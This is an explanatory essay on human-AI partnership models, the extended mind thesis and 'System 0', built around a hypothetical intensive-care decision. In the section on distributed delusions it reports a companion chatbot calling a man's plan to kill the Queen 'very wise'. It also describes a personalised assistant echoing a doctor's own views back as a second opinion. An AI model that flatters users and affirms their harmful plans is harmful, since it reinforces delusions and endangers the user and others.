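# Human-AI partnership models of cognition and the human as moral arbiter

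## What partnership models claim

Partnership models of cognition describe work with artificial intelligence (AI) as joint thinking, in which a person and a machine each supply what the other lacks. The models make two claims. The extension claim is that AI, when used, becomes part of a person's thinking or at least enlarges it. The arbiter claim is that humans should have the final say on moral questions when they work with AI. Proponents tend to state the two together. The American Medical Association, for example, calls AI "augmented intelligence" that should support and not supplant clinical judgement, as Prahl and Li note in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* (2025). "Augmented" expresses the extension claim, and "not supplant" is close to the arbiter claim.

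A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. An intensive-care doctor is treating a 71-year-old man who has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke. He left no written instructions. His daughter remembers him saying that he would hate to live in a nursing home, and his son wants treatment to continue. The doctor gives the man's record to an AI assistant that runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Within two minutes, the assistant summarises four hundred pages of notes, estimates his chance of living independently again at one in twenty, and drafts a decision to withdraw ventilation. The doctor reads the draft, changes two sentences and signs it.

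The extension claim is about what happened in the doctor's thinking between opening the record and signing, while the arbiter claim is about who ought to decide whether the ventilator stops. Either can be true without the other. If she skimmed the draft, the assistant extended her thinking very little, but she still had the final say. If she used every line of it to think harder and a hospital rule then gave the decision to an automated score, the assistant extended her thinking but she had no final say. The arbiter claim rules out the machine as the one who decides, but it doesn't specify which human should. The patient (through his daughter), an ethics committee or a court might have more right to decide than the doctor.

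The field's vocabulary makes it easy to miss that one party can take the initiative while another holds the authority. Prahl and Li collected 60 definitions of human-machine terms and coded each for "agency locus", a single scale from human-led to machine-led that covers both initiative and authority. One point on that scale could not describe the intensive-care case, in which the assistant took much of the initiative and the doctor kept the authority.

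### From symbiosis to language models

The idea of partnership dates back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which proposed a "very close coupling" of people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. Licklider, an American psychologist, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it explains why he divided the work as he did. The four-hundred-page summary is the kind of work he wanted to hand over. The one-in-twenty estimate also fits his proposal, since he expected computers to make elementary evaluations of possible actions wherever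 the statistics allowed, but the draft decision does not.

Proponents of modern partnership models often claim Licklider as an ancestor, but he fits the role awkwardly. He contrasted symbiosis with what he called, after an earlier writer, "mechanically extended man", where the machine lengthens the human arm or eye. He compared symbiosis to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two different organisms that cannot live apart. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he guessed that the interim of joint work might last 10 years or 500. This is a forecast about what people and machines will each be good at, so it doesn't support the claim that a doctor has a *right* to decide however good the machine becomes.

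The extension claim owes more to Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. Engelbart, an engineer, treated a trained human and their language, artifacts and methods as a single system. On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to that system, and the human's native intelligence is unchanged. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts and judges them. The clerk draws the views, stores the specifications, and computes that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides whether that matters enough to move the window.

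Engelbart also singled out an "executive capability", the capacity to call on the right sub-process at the right moment, which he said stems from habit, intuition and prejudice as well as learned method. He assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem comes out of the person's own mental structure, and that all the earlier activity serves to bring that structure to the point where the decision can emerge. By that standard, a draft succeeds if it leaves the doctor understanding her patient better, and fails as augmentation if she signs it without understanding, even if it is correct.

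The favourite evidence for partnership models comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, organised a match in which each player used a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine checked tactics while the human planned strategy. A month earlier he had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with club-level ratings and three computers won it against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' better process. People now call such human-computer teams centaurs.

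In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, describe their process. They usually narrowed each position to three candidate moves or fewer, drawing on their own experience or a consensus of the programs. They split the lines between them and compared the evaluations of different programs, whose typical errors they had studied. In the decisive game, which they won, they passed over a pawn move that almost every program ranked first and played a queen move that they thought would disrupt their opponent's plan.

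The evidence on how long the human contribution stayed useful is less encouraging. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, says that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle chess events of 2005 to 2008, but the results within those years are mixed. According to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in a field of 112 in the stage before the 2007 finals. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that it then finished sixth in the final, which a human-led team won. In correspondence chess, where the rules permit programs, strong events now regularly end without a single win, according to Edwards (2023) in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Edwards, the reigning world champion at the time, adds that one of his own wins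 in the title event came from an opponent's clerical error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws the general lesson that a human contribution that helped while programs were imperfect may become neutral or harmful as they improve.

The division of labour shifted again with language models. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation and left people to compose thoughts, whereas generative AI also takes over composition, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They propose shifting the human role towards specifying the task, verifying the output and overseeing the whole process. In the intensive-care case, the assistant did the composing by choosing which facts to combine and what conclusion to draw from them. Licklider and Engelbart had both left that work mainly to people.

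### What the doctor may have handed over

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work that a task requires. The doctor offloads when she lets the assistant read the notes, but the term doesn't specify what she does with the effort saved. If she uses it to ask the daughter exactly what her father said and when, and to check the prognosis against the latest scan, the assistant has enlarged her thinking, which is extension. If she accepts the recommendation and moves on to the next bed, the assistant has done the thinking in her place, which is substitution. The software, draft and signature could be identical in both cases, so no one could tell from the paperwork which had occurred.

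Extension in this everyday sense is a weaker claim than the philosophers' extended mind thesis, which holds that outside objects can literally be parts of a mind. It also differs from the claim that a pair outperforms its better member. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that showing improved human performance does not establish synergy between human and machine. For example, a weak doctor might think much better with the assistant and still do worse than the assistant alone.

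The judgement that partnership models reserve for people has two parts as well. Preference-setting means deciding which goals to pursue and what counts as success. For this patient, it includes deciding whether survival in a nursing home would be a good outcome or the one he dreaded, which no scan can settle. Verification competence is the ability to tell whether an output is correct or acceptable. The doctor exercises it if she notices that the one-in-twenty figure rests on a scan from the first week, before the swelling in the brain went down. She needs both, because if she understood the man's values but not his prognosis, she might end ventilation for someone who could have gone home.

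Licklider assigned both criteria and evaluations to people, so he had no reason to ask what would happen if machines caught up on only one. Chess shows why the question matters. The rules of the game fix what counts as success, so Cramton and Stephen had almost no preferences to set, and nearly everything they added was method and verification. Their victory is decent evidence that careful checking could improve on the programs of 2005, but not that people choose the right ends, because nobody in the tournament had to choose any.

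Verification competence also depends on the machine being checked. The two amateurs knew where their programs went wrong, but Edwards has to look much harder to find such errors. A better prognostic model could likewise make errors harder for the doctor to find, but it would not answer the question of what this man would have wanted. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* expects a similar change in research, with people moving into choosing objectives and weighing social consequences as machines take over other tasks.

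### Four things "moral arbiter" can mean

Having the "final say" can mean four things. The moral arbiter may be the source of moral standards, in that the patient's own values, the law on consent and the hospital's policy come from people, and the assistant applies them. The arbiter may instead judge the particular case, weighing the daughter's memory against the son's hope and reaching a verdict. The arbiter may hold a veto, with the power to stop a bad verdict but no need to reach one independently. Or the arbiter may be the person who answers for the result, who must explain it to the family and face the inquiry if it was wrong.

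One person can fill all four roles, but often several people share them, and a person can hold one in name only. A doctor who signs a recommendation after only skimming it is accountable for a judgment she did not make, although she could have vetoed it. Engineers' terms for human control make similar distinctions. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose participation the system needs to function, from one "on the loop", who monitors it and may intervene, and one "over the loop", who has power over its goals and constraints. These arrangements roughly suit a judge, a veto-holder and a source of standards, respectively, but none guarantees that anyone will answer for the outcome.

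So two people can both endorse the arbiter claim and disagree about the doctor. One is satisfied if humans wrote the policy the assistant followed, while the other wants a human to have considered this man's case before the ventilator is turned off.

### The argument for partnership

Joined together, the two claims yield an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI extends a person's thinking.
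2. Extension leaves the person's moral judgement intact.
3. Humans ought to have the final say on moral questions.
4. So partnership, in which AI extends thinking and a human has the final say, is a safe and proper arrangement.

The premise that AI extends thinking is factual once "extends" is defined, and the contrast between the two ways of using the draft suggests that it is true of some uses and false of others. The premise that this extension leaves moral judgement intact is also mainly factual, because it is a claim about psychology that experiments can bear on, although "intact" presupposes some standard of good moral judgement. For instance, the draft on the doctor's screen might call further treatment "futile", and that word could shape what she counts as success before she has checked any numbers. The premise that humans ought to have the final say is moral. Measurements of accuracy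 cannot establish it alone, and some of its defenders would not want such measurements. Lazaros and colleagues report the view that morality and accountability should stay with humans whatever machines can do.

The conclusion makes both a moral and a factual claim. "Proper" depends on the moral premise and "safe" on the factual ones, but these premises are not enough to establish safety. Even if the doctor *ought* to have the final say, she may not use it, or may lack the time and knowledge to use it well.

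Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that language stores structures of human understanding that AI systems learn to model and extend. It calls AI a genuine extension of human intelligence and adds that "precisely because of that, humans remain responsible" for how it is understood, governed and used. This inference is too quick, because showing that AI extends the accumulated understanding in human writing is far from showing that it extends a particular doctor's thinking about a case. The article assigns this responsibility chiefly to the builders of AI systems and holds that they cannot delegate it to models or share it with them. That may well be right, but it does not settle whether the doctor should judge the case, hold a veto over the AI's draft or merely answer for it.

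The two claims are hard to join because a strong version of one may weaken the other. If the assistant has become part of the doctor's thinking, its draft is in some sense already her own thought, and her signature is no longer an independent check on it. It would then be true almost by definition that a human decided, even if she only skimmed the draft. She can restore the check by keeping the assistant separate from her own reasoning, perhaps by writing down her view before she opens the draft. But then she is treating it as an adviser whose work she has to inspect, which is a weaker extension of her thinking than partnership models often describe.

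## When AI counts as part of a person's thinking

The strong version of the extension claim, on which the assistant is literally part of the doctor's mind, goes back to a thirteen-page paper by two philosophers. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some of a person's thinking, and even some of their beliefs, can lie outside the head. (According to a footnote, they put their names in order of how strongly they believed this.)

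Clark and Chalmers open with an example from Tetris, the computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can check whether a shape fits by rotating it mentally, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to select the button. They then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. That difference can't settle whether the button's work also counts as thinking, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

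The parity principle generalises the button example. If something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. The person and the object form a "coupled system", as Clark and Chalmers call it, in which each acts on the other, and taking the object away lowers the person's competence just as removing part of the brain would.

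Gertler, a philosopher critical of the thesis, separates this claim about outside processing from a more contentious one about outside beliefs. The case for outside beliefs rests on two fictional examples. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

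They talk this way because it makes explanations simpler. We could say that Otto believed the address was in his notebook and that the notebook gave 53rd Street, but then we would have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything he does. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and on their account he believes that the museum is there, so his belief differs from Otto's even though his brain is the same.

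Not every handy object qualifies. Clark later remarked that nobody would credit him with knowing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because he had paid for it and found room for it in the garage. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, lists the four features of Otto's case that Clark and Chalmers turned into conditions:

1. Constant availability: the notebook is always there, and Otto uses it as a matter of course.
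2. Easy access: he can get at the information directly.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads without checking it.
4. Past conscious endorsement: he accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

### An assistant with a memory

Suppose the intensive-care doctor has used the same AI assistant for two years, and it stores what she tells it. It can recall a note she dictated last month saying that a patient's daughter prefers to talk in the evening. It can also produce something new, such as the one-in-twenty estimate for her stroke patient.

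The assistant seems to meet the condition of constant availability, since she carries it on her phone much as Otto carries his notebook. But Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, points out that Otto's notebook contains his information, whereas a phone only gives access to information held elsewhere. In a hospital basement with no signal, she has the phone but can't reach the notes. An occasional outage needn't disqualify the assistant, because Clark and Chalmers observe that brains also lose capacities temporarily, through sleep or drink. So the assistant meets the condition as long as the hospital subscribes to it.

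It also passes on easy access, but some of what she accesses doesn't exist until she asks for it. Otto's page reads "53rd Street" before he opens it, which makes it plausible that he already holds the belief. Her dictated note also exists before she looks it up, but the one-in-twenty estimate does not. A language model composes its answer when someone asks, by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, and a differently worded question might produce a different number. Since there was no settled estimate before she asked, it is hard to say she believed it all along.

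The condition of past conscious endorsement divides the assistant's work in the same way. She accepted the note about the daughter when she dictated it, but she has never seen the estimate. Clark's later list, as Smart quotes it, has only three conditions and omits past endorsement, so under that list the estimate could still count as part of her thinking.

The last condition, automatic endorsement, depends almost entirely on the doctor. In Clark's later wording, a person should accept the information "more or less automatically" and trust it about as much as a clear memory. He contrasts this with other people's opinions, which we usually scrutinise. The assistant meets the condition if the doctor takes its estimate straight into her reasoning, but not if she opens the latest scan to check it, because she is then treating the assistant like a colleague.

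This result is awkward because language models make mistakes, often in the same fluent tone as their correct answers, so a careful doctor checks their output. Her checking keeps the assistant from counting as part of her mind, yet the assistant does count as part of the mind of a careless doctor who accepts whatever appears on the screen. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". They also regard automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail.

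A defender of the extended mind can reply that the condition of automatic endorsement was never about good practice. Twin Otto endorses his notebook automatically, and it sends him to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers were describing how a belief works in someone's life, and false beliefs work in the same way as true ones. A defender might add that nobody should feel insulted to learn that a resource is not part of their mind. This reply rescues the thesis as a description, but it is less helpful to partnership models, which offer extension as a goal. Extension is a poor goal if the careless doctor is the one whose mind the assistant has extended.

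Another possible reply is that the assistant has earned the doctor's trust. The doctor might check its recall of allergies against the patients' charts for six months, find no errors, and stop checking. The words "more or less" leave room for this, and people presumably come to trust their own notebooks in a similar way. But a track record is only useful if the thing being trusted stays the same. The philosopher Robert Clowes imagines a Cloud-Otto, who keeps his favourite New York places in an app. In Osler's (2025) retelling in *Hallucinating with AI*, the app's owner changes the free service so that it returns a general top ten instead of Otto's own list. Otto goes on trusting it and visits places he never chose. Six months of accurate recall of allergies would also be weak evidence of how well the assistant predicts recovery from a stroke.

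### Three reasons to resist

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse what causes thinking with what constitutes it. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are closely coupled to it but are not part of it. In the same way, a notebook that Otto always has with him, uses and trusts may constantly influence his thinking without being part of it. On their view, whether something counts as thinking depends on its own nature, so we need a "mark of the cognitive", a test that separates thinking from everything else.

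Piredda describes Adams and Aizawa's two-part test for whether a process is cognitive. First, it must involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, unlike that of traffic lights, flags and written words. Second, it must run on particular mechanisms of the kind that psychologists study, which as far as anyone knows occur in brains. Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking *could* extend beyond the brain, but deny that it actually does.

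An AI assistant seems to fail the part about meaning. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) compare AI to a road sign, although they are otherwise keen to include it in human thinking. A stop sign gets its purpose from the people who put it up and doesn't know that it is there to stop cars. They say generative AI's purpose is borrowed in the same way, except that AI can also produce new signs.

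Piredda's best reply draws on Adams and Aizawa's admission that it is unclear how much of each cognitive process must have underived meaning. If only some of it must, then Otto's brain can supply that part and the notebook the rest. Clark never suggested that an entire thinker could be built out of notebooks. On mechanisms, Piredda points out that human short-term memory holds around five to seven letters, and that we wouldn't deny memory to an animal with a different limit. These replies seem enough to show that the proposed test doesn't confine thinking to the skull.

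She argues that defenders of the extended mind should "bite the bullet" and say that close coupling is how we ought to decide where a cognitive system begins and ends. After all, the nerve and the muscle do belong to one neuromuscular system. She may be right, but that isn't enough to support partnership models. A doctor and her assistant can form a single system that reaches decisions, which is roughly what Engelbart held in 1962, but that doesn't make the assistant's share of the work the doctor's own. If the daughter asks whether the doctor considered her father's case, it won't do to say that a system containing the doctor considered it.

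Another worry, called cognitive bloat, is that the conditions count too much as part of a person's thinking. Someone who carries a phone and trusts an online encyclopaedia has reliable, easy access to millions of articles. If that is enough for belief, this person already believes nearly all of them, including those they will never open. The garage joke doesn't answer this worry, because a phone is much easier to reach than a garage.

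For *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, Smart (2021) built a working app that identifies paintings. A user wearing a mixed-reality headset looks at a painting and taps the air or says "identify". The app photographs the scene, sends the picture to an online image-recognition service, checks up to five of the returned keywords against a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, and displays the title and artist beside the canvas. Smart imagines two people who recognise exactly the same paintings: Gustav, who uses the app, and Frida, who knows about art. Smart suggests that if Frida knows who painted them, it is hard to see why Gustav doesn't. Smart then asks whether the usual conditions for counting a tool as part of a person's thinking apply to every kind of extension or only reflect the peculiarities of a paper notebook.

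Requiring past conscious endorsement would stop the bloat, since Gustav has never accepted most of what the app could tell him. But people mostly use language models to get text they haven't seen before, and the condition would prevent any of that text from counting as part of their minds when it arrived. A defender who keeps the condition can treat the assistant as extending the doctor's mind only as a store of old notes, while one who drops it risks implying that she believes the contents of the internet. Smart's app also displays a copy of the painting it has identified, so that the user can compare it with the one on the wall. This suits the careful doctor better than Otto, since the designer evidently did not expect everyone to endorse the answer automatically.

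The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a more modest account, called embedded cognition, on which tools support thought without becoming part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018) explains that the dispute with the extended mind is over whether anything we used to call the environment is literally part of the mind. A believer in embedded cognition can agree that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that the notebook is part of his mind. According to Piredda, part of Rupert's case is that artificial memory differs significantly from biological memory. Piredda answers that we should define memory broadly, as a capacity to retain things, which makes such differences matter less.

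Clark and Chalmers would answer with their argument from simplicity, that we can explain what Otto does more simply without mentioning the notebook every time. That argument is fairly persuasive about Otto, but it works against them in the intensive-care unit. If someone asked why the doctor stopped the ventilator, the answer might be that she believed the patient had a one-in-twenty chance. Investigators would immediately ask where the number came from, which scan it was based on and whether she had looked at the scan herself. The explanation has to mention the assistant because it can go wrong in ways that her memory can't. Rupert's description is therefore more natural for an assistant that composes new claims, whatever one says about notebooks.

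### Loosening the conditions

Many philosophers sympathetic to Clark and Chalmers no longer treat the comparison with Otto's notebook as the standard. Writers of the "second wave", as Osler describes them, hold that a tool can extend thinking by doing something the brain does badly, instead of copying what the brain does. For example, actors at the Globe Theatre in London had to remember an enormous number of parts, and they were helped by props, diagrams of the plot and the stage itself, which was useful because it was nothing like a memory.

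In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied this way of thinking to AI. They described an "AI extender" as an AI system coupled so tightly to a person's thinking that removing it would take away the abilities it provides, in contrast to an autonomous system that thinks in the person's place. Their examples include software that tags and sorts someone's experiences to make them easier to recall, a kind of hearing aid that supplies what the user missed in a conversation, and help with reading other people's emotions. Margondai and colleagues note that the definition does not require automatic endorsement, so the careful doctor can check every estimate and still have an extender. Unlike a calculator, an extender adapts to its user, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned that it could lead to dependence, weakened abilities, lost privacy and manipulation.

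The removal test is rather weak by itself. The doctor would also lose abilities if someone took away her senior nurse or the hospital's electricity, and neither is part of her mind. Whether AI counts as part of her thinking therefore depends mostly on the phrase "coupled so tightly", and we still have to ask how tight the coupling must be.

Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, also say that Hernández-Orallo and Vold wrongly assume that AI can extend thinking only to the extent that it is not autonomous, and that extension always enhances the user's abilities. In response, they borrow the philosopher Marco Fasoli's classification of cognitive artefacts by their relationship to the user's own mental processes. Roughly, a constitutive artefact is part of the process itself, a complementary artefact supports a process that the user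 carries out, and a substitutive artefact carries out the process for the user.

Fasoli's scheme has the advantage of classifying relationships, so the same software can fall under every heading. The doctor's assistant is complementary when she uses its draft to think harder and substitutive when she signs the draft unread. It might be constitutive if she formed her view by arguing through the case with it, and would have reached a different view, or none, without it. On this view, there is no general answer to whether the assistant extends her mind, so buyers of hospital software should be suspicious of anyone who offers one.

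Another way to loosen the conditions is to make extension a matter of degree. Richard Heersmink proposed dimensions along which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. Osler, who adopts this approach, lists them: how much information flows between person and tool and how intensively, how accessible the tool is, how lasting the relationship is, how far the user trusts it, how transparent it is in use (whether the user thinks *through* it or has to think *about* it), how easily the user can interpret what it offers, how personal it is, and how much it changes the user's thinking. Otto's notebook scores highly on almost all of these, while a metro map used on a visit of a few days scores much lower.

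Treating integration as a matter of degree reduces the problem of the careful doctor but does not remove it. Trust is only one of several dimensions, so her habit of checking the assistant no longer rules it out as part of her thinking. But checking still lowers the assistant's score, so, other things being equal, her careless colleague counts as more integrated with the assistant than she does.

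Transparency causes a further difficulty, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate with a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's stroke. The player feels nothing odd and may be in perfect flow. With an ordinary racket, that feeling would be a sign that the player alone controlled the racket. But the smart racket also anticipates the player and intervenes, at a scale the player doesn't fully notice, so the feeling of seamlessness is no longer evidence of who is in charge. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that the older theories assumed only the human contributed purposeful moves, and they compare the new situation to pottery in which the clay has begun to shape itself by predicting what the potter will do next.

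The term "midtended" cognition was coined for thinking that falls between an intention that comes from within and an extension into a passive tool. It occurs when a generative system's interventions become part of a person's intentional making of a product, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The original example needs no computer. Someone at a conference is saying that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker thanks the colleague and uses the word to finish the sentence, which expresses an opinion the speaker really held.

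Midtended cognition differs from related forms of human-machine interaction in width and depth. Width is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the human and machine contributions interleave. At the shallow end, the person and the machine exchange finished pieces such as paragraphs and pictures, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call conversation. Midtended cognition is deeper, at the level of single words or strokes, and they imagine still deeper systems connected directly to the brain.

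By this measure, much of what people do with chatbots is conversation. The doctor who asks for a draft and gets a complete one has had an exchange with something outside her. If she were typing her own note, hesitated over a word, and accepted the software's suggestion of "futile", that would be midtended cognition. The suggestion is a smaller intervention than the draft, but it is more closely involved in her thinking and probably harder to notice afterwards. A reviewer can ask her what she thought of the draft, but she may not remember that the software suggested "futile".

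The definition's weak point is the sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or a fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. The result could feel equally like their own in each case. The reason hardly matters for the speaker at the conference, but it matters a good deal whether a doctor who has just described a man's treatment as futile chose the word because it fit her judgment or merely accepted the suggestion.

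### What Clark says now

In the abstract of *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) still argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of the coming age. On this view, human thought was never purely biological, so the worry that chatbots contaminate it would also apply to writing.

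That is a useful corrective, but it doesn't tell anyone which hybrids to build. Later writers credit the same article with an answer called "extended cognitive hygiene". *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026), a conceptual paper with no data of its own, describes it as the critical practices that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person who delegates. On this view, people should be as discerning about what they hand over to AI as they are about what they let into their heads.

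Adhikari describes what can happen without such practices. Someone who directs an AI through a research problem can feel like a manager with a capable junior, setting the task and correcting the results. But a manager who can't verify the results is only approving them. Adhikari suggests that over a long session, the same person can pass from judging the work to approving it while still feeling like a manager. This is a description of how the work feels, based partly on his own experience of writing a thesis, and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

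Hygiene is hard to reconcile with the 1998 conditions, because it requires the scrutiny that automatic endorsement rules out. One could reconcile them by doing the scrutiny in advance. The doctor would decide carefully which resources to rely on, and for what, and then rely on them without checking each time. This works well for Otto's notebook. But an assistant that composes new claims and changes with every update would also need scrutiny during use, which would make it a consultant again rather than part of the doctor's thinking.

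*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) bears on this less than its title suggests, because it asks whether a database extends a language model, which is a separate matter from whether the model extends the person using it. The researchers connected a language model to a searchable database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The paper concludes that the database does not extend the model in the way the notebook extends Otto.

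### Extended minds can be worse minds

The extended mind thesis does not imply that extending a mind improves it. Twin Otto's extended mind, for example, contains an error that his unextended mind would not have contained. Yet partnership models usually treat extension as a gain, as did Hernández-Orallo and Vold, if Cassinadri and Bianchini read them correctly.

Osler develops the point with an LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot that remembers their past conversations. The chatbot scores highly on Heersmink's dimensions because it is easy to reach, familiar and tailored to him, and he trusts it. One day he asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. The chatbot might even produce a picture of him standing in it. Osler argues that if the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, he has *misremembered*, not merely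 received false information from a machine, and the false memory is spread across the two of them. She calls such cases distributed delusions, using "delusion" more loosely than a psychiatrist would.

Her main example is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. In the preceding weeks, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot made with the Replika app. Sarai replied that the plan was "very wise" and that he was well trained. Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

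In this case the delusion began with Chail, and his conversations with the chatbot sustained and elaborated it. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool and a companion. Chail used it to record and develop his plans, as he might once have used a journal, and its approval made his private fantasy feel like a reality that someone else shared. A human confidant might have asked awkward questions or looked alarmed.

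One may doubt that the delusion was literally spread across Chail and his phone. Adams and Aizawa would say that the chatbot only influenced his thinking, and a single case involving a man with psychosis can't decide between the two descriptions or show what he would have done without the chatbot. But the case is a revealing test of the 1998 conditions. Sarai was on his phone whenever he wanted it. He seems to have accepted its statements without much resistance, and he had believed its central message before he typed it in. By those standards, Chail's chatbot has a better claim to be part of his mind than the careful doctor's assistant has to be part of hers.

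Her own risk is much less dramatic. After two years, the assistant has a long record of how she thinks about old men on ventilators, and it can tailor its answers to her views. Suppose she suspects that this patient would rather die than live in a nursing home, and the assistant agrees. This may feel like a second opinion, but to the extent that the assistant is working from her past views, it is repeating her own opinion back to her.

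## Whether AI is a partner, a layer beneath thought or a rival

So far the doctor has asked the assistant for something and then checked or accepted the answer, but much AI acts before anyone asks. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, described an example to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. When he and a colleague were looking for somewhere to have dinner in Los Angeles, Google Maps showed them very different sets of nearby restaurants because it had tailored each map to its owner's past behaviour. However carefully they compared the restaurants on their screens, the software had already selected which ones they saw.

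### A layer before thought

Riva and his co-authors call this kind of AI System 0. The name extends the distinction, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) describes System 0 as an artificial layer beneath both that shapes the information they work with.

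Suppose that the intensive-care unit's software also prepares the doctor's morning list. Overnight it goes through every patient's record, using two years of her clicks to identify which results she tends to open first. It ranks the patients and picks a line to show under each name. At seven she reads "stroke, day 21, poor outlook, family divided" and forms an impression almost at once, using System 1. She then uses System 2 to reason about whether to call a family meeting, relying mostly on the facts on the screen. Whatever she opens or skips affects the next night's list. The software strongly influences which patients she considers, even though she makes the final decision about each of them.

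Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, identify three distinctive features of such systems. The systems learn from a person's behaviour to predict and steer what the person does next, they judge what is relevant before the person has formed a question, and they become harder to notice the better they fit the person's routine. "System 0" covers all the AI systems a person deals with, but only as much of their output as the person can take in. The doctor's System 0 would include the morning list and the map on her phone, but not the twentieth page of search results. Ganapini and colleagues add that not all AI is System 0 yet.

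System 0 may not be new, since people have always had their information sorted for them. Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper sends the same pages to everyone, whereas System 0 adapts to each reader. But a junior doctor who has presented cases to the same consultant for two years also adapts to what she likes to hear. Software does this more constantly and less visibly, which is a difference of degree. This leaves System 0 open to the objection that Ganapini and colleagues raise against Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, in which AI is a "System 3" that people consult. They argue that if AI only intensifies our old habit of deferring to experts, we arguably don't need a new cognitive system to explain it.

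The label "System 0" isn't settled either. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses the term for bodily processes that come before thought. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer "System Beta" for the AI version, to show that it happens outside human cognition.

His preference matters because the theory's proponents want System 0 to count as part of the mind. In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) claim that AI meets key conditions for cognitive extension, which they take from Heersmink's dimensions. Ganapini and colleagues argue that information flows continuously in both directions, reliability grows with habitual use, many people trust AI, it becomes more transparent as it spreads across devices, and personalisation is built in.

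Some of this argument is weak. Daily use makes a person rely on a system more without making the system more reliable. "Transparency" also has two meanings here. The morning list is transparent in that the doctor thinks about her patients rather than the list when she uses it, but she can't see how it ranks them. Ganapini and colleagues count the first kind of transparency as evidence of integration and the hidden ranking as a danger.

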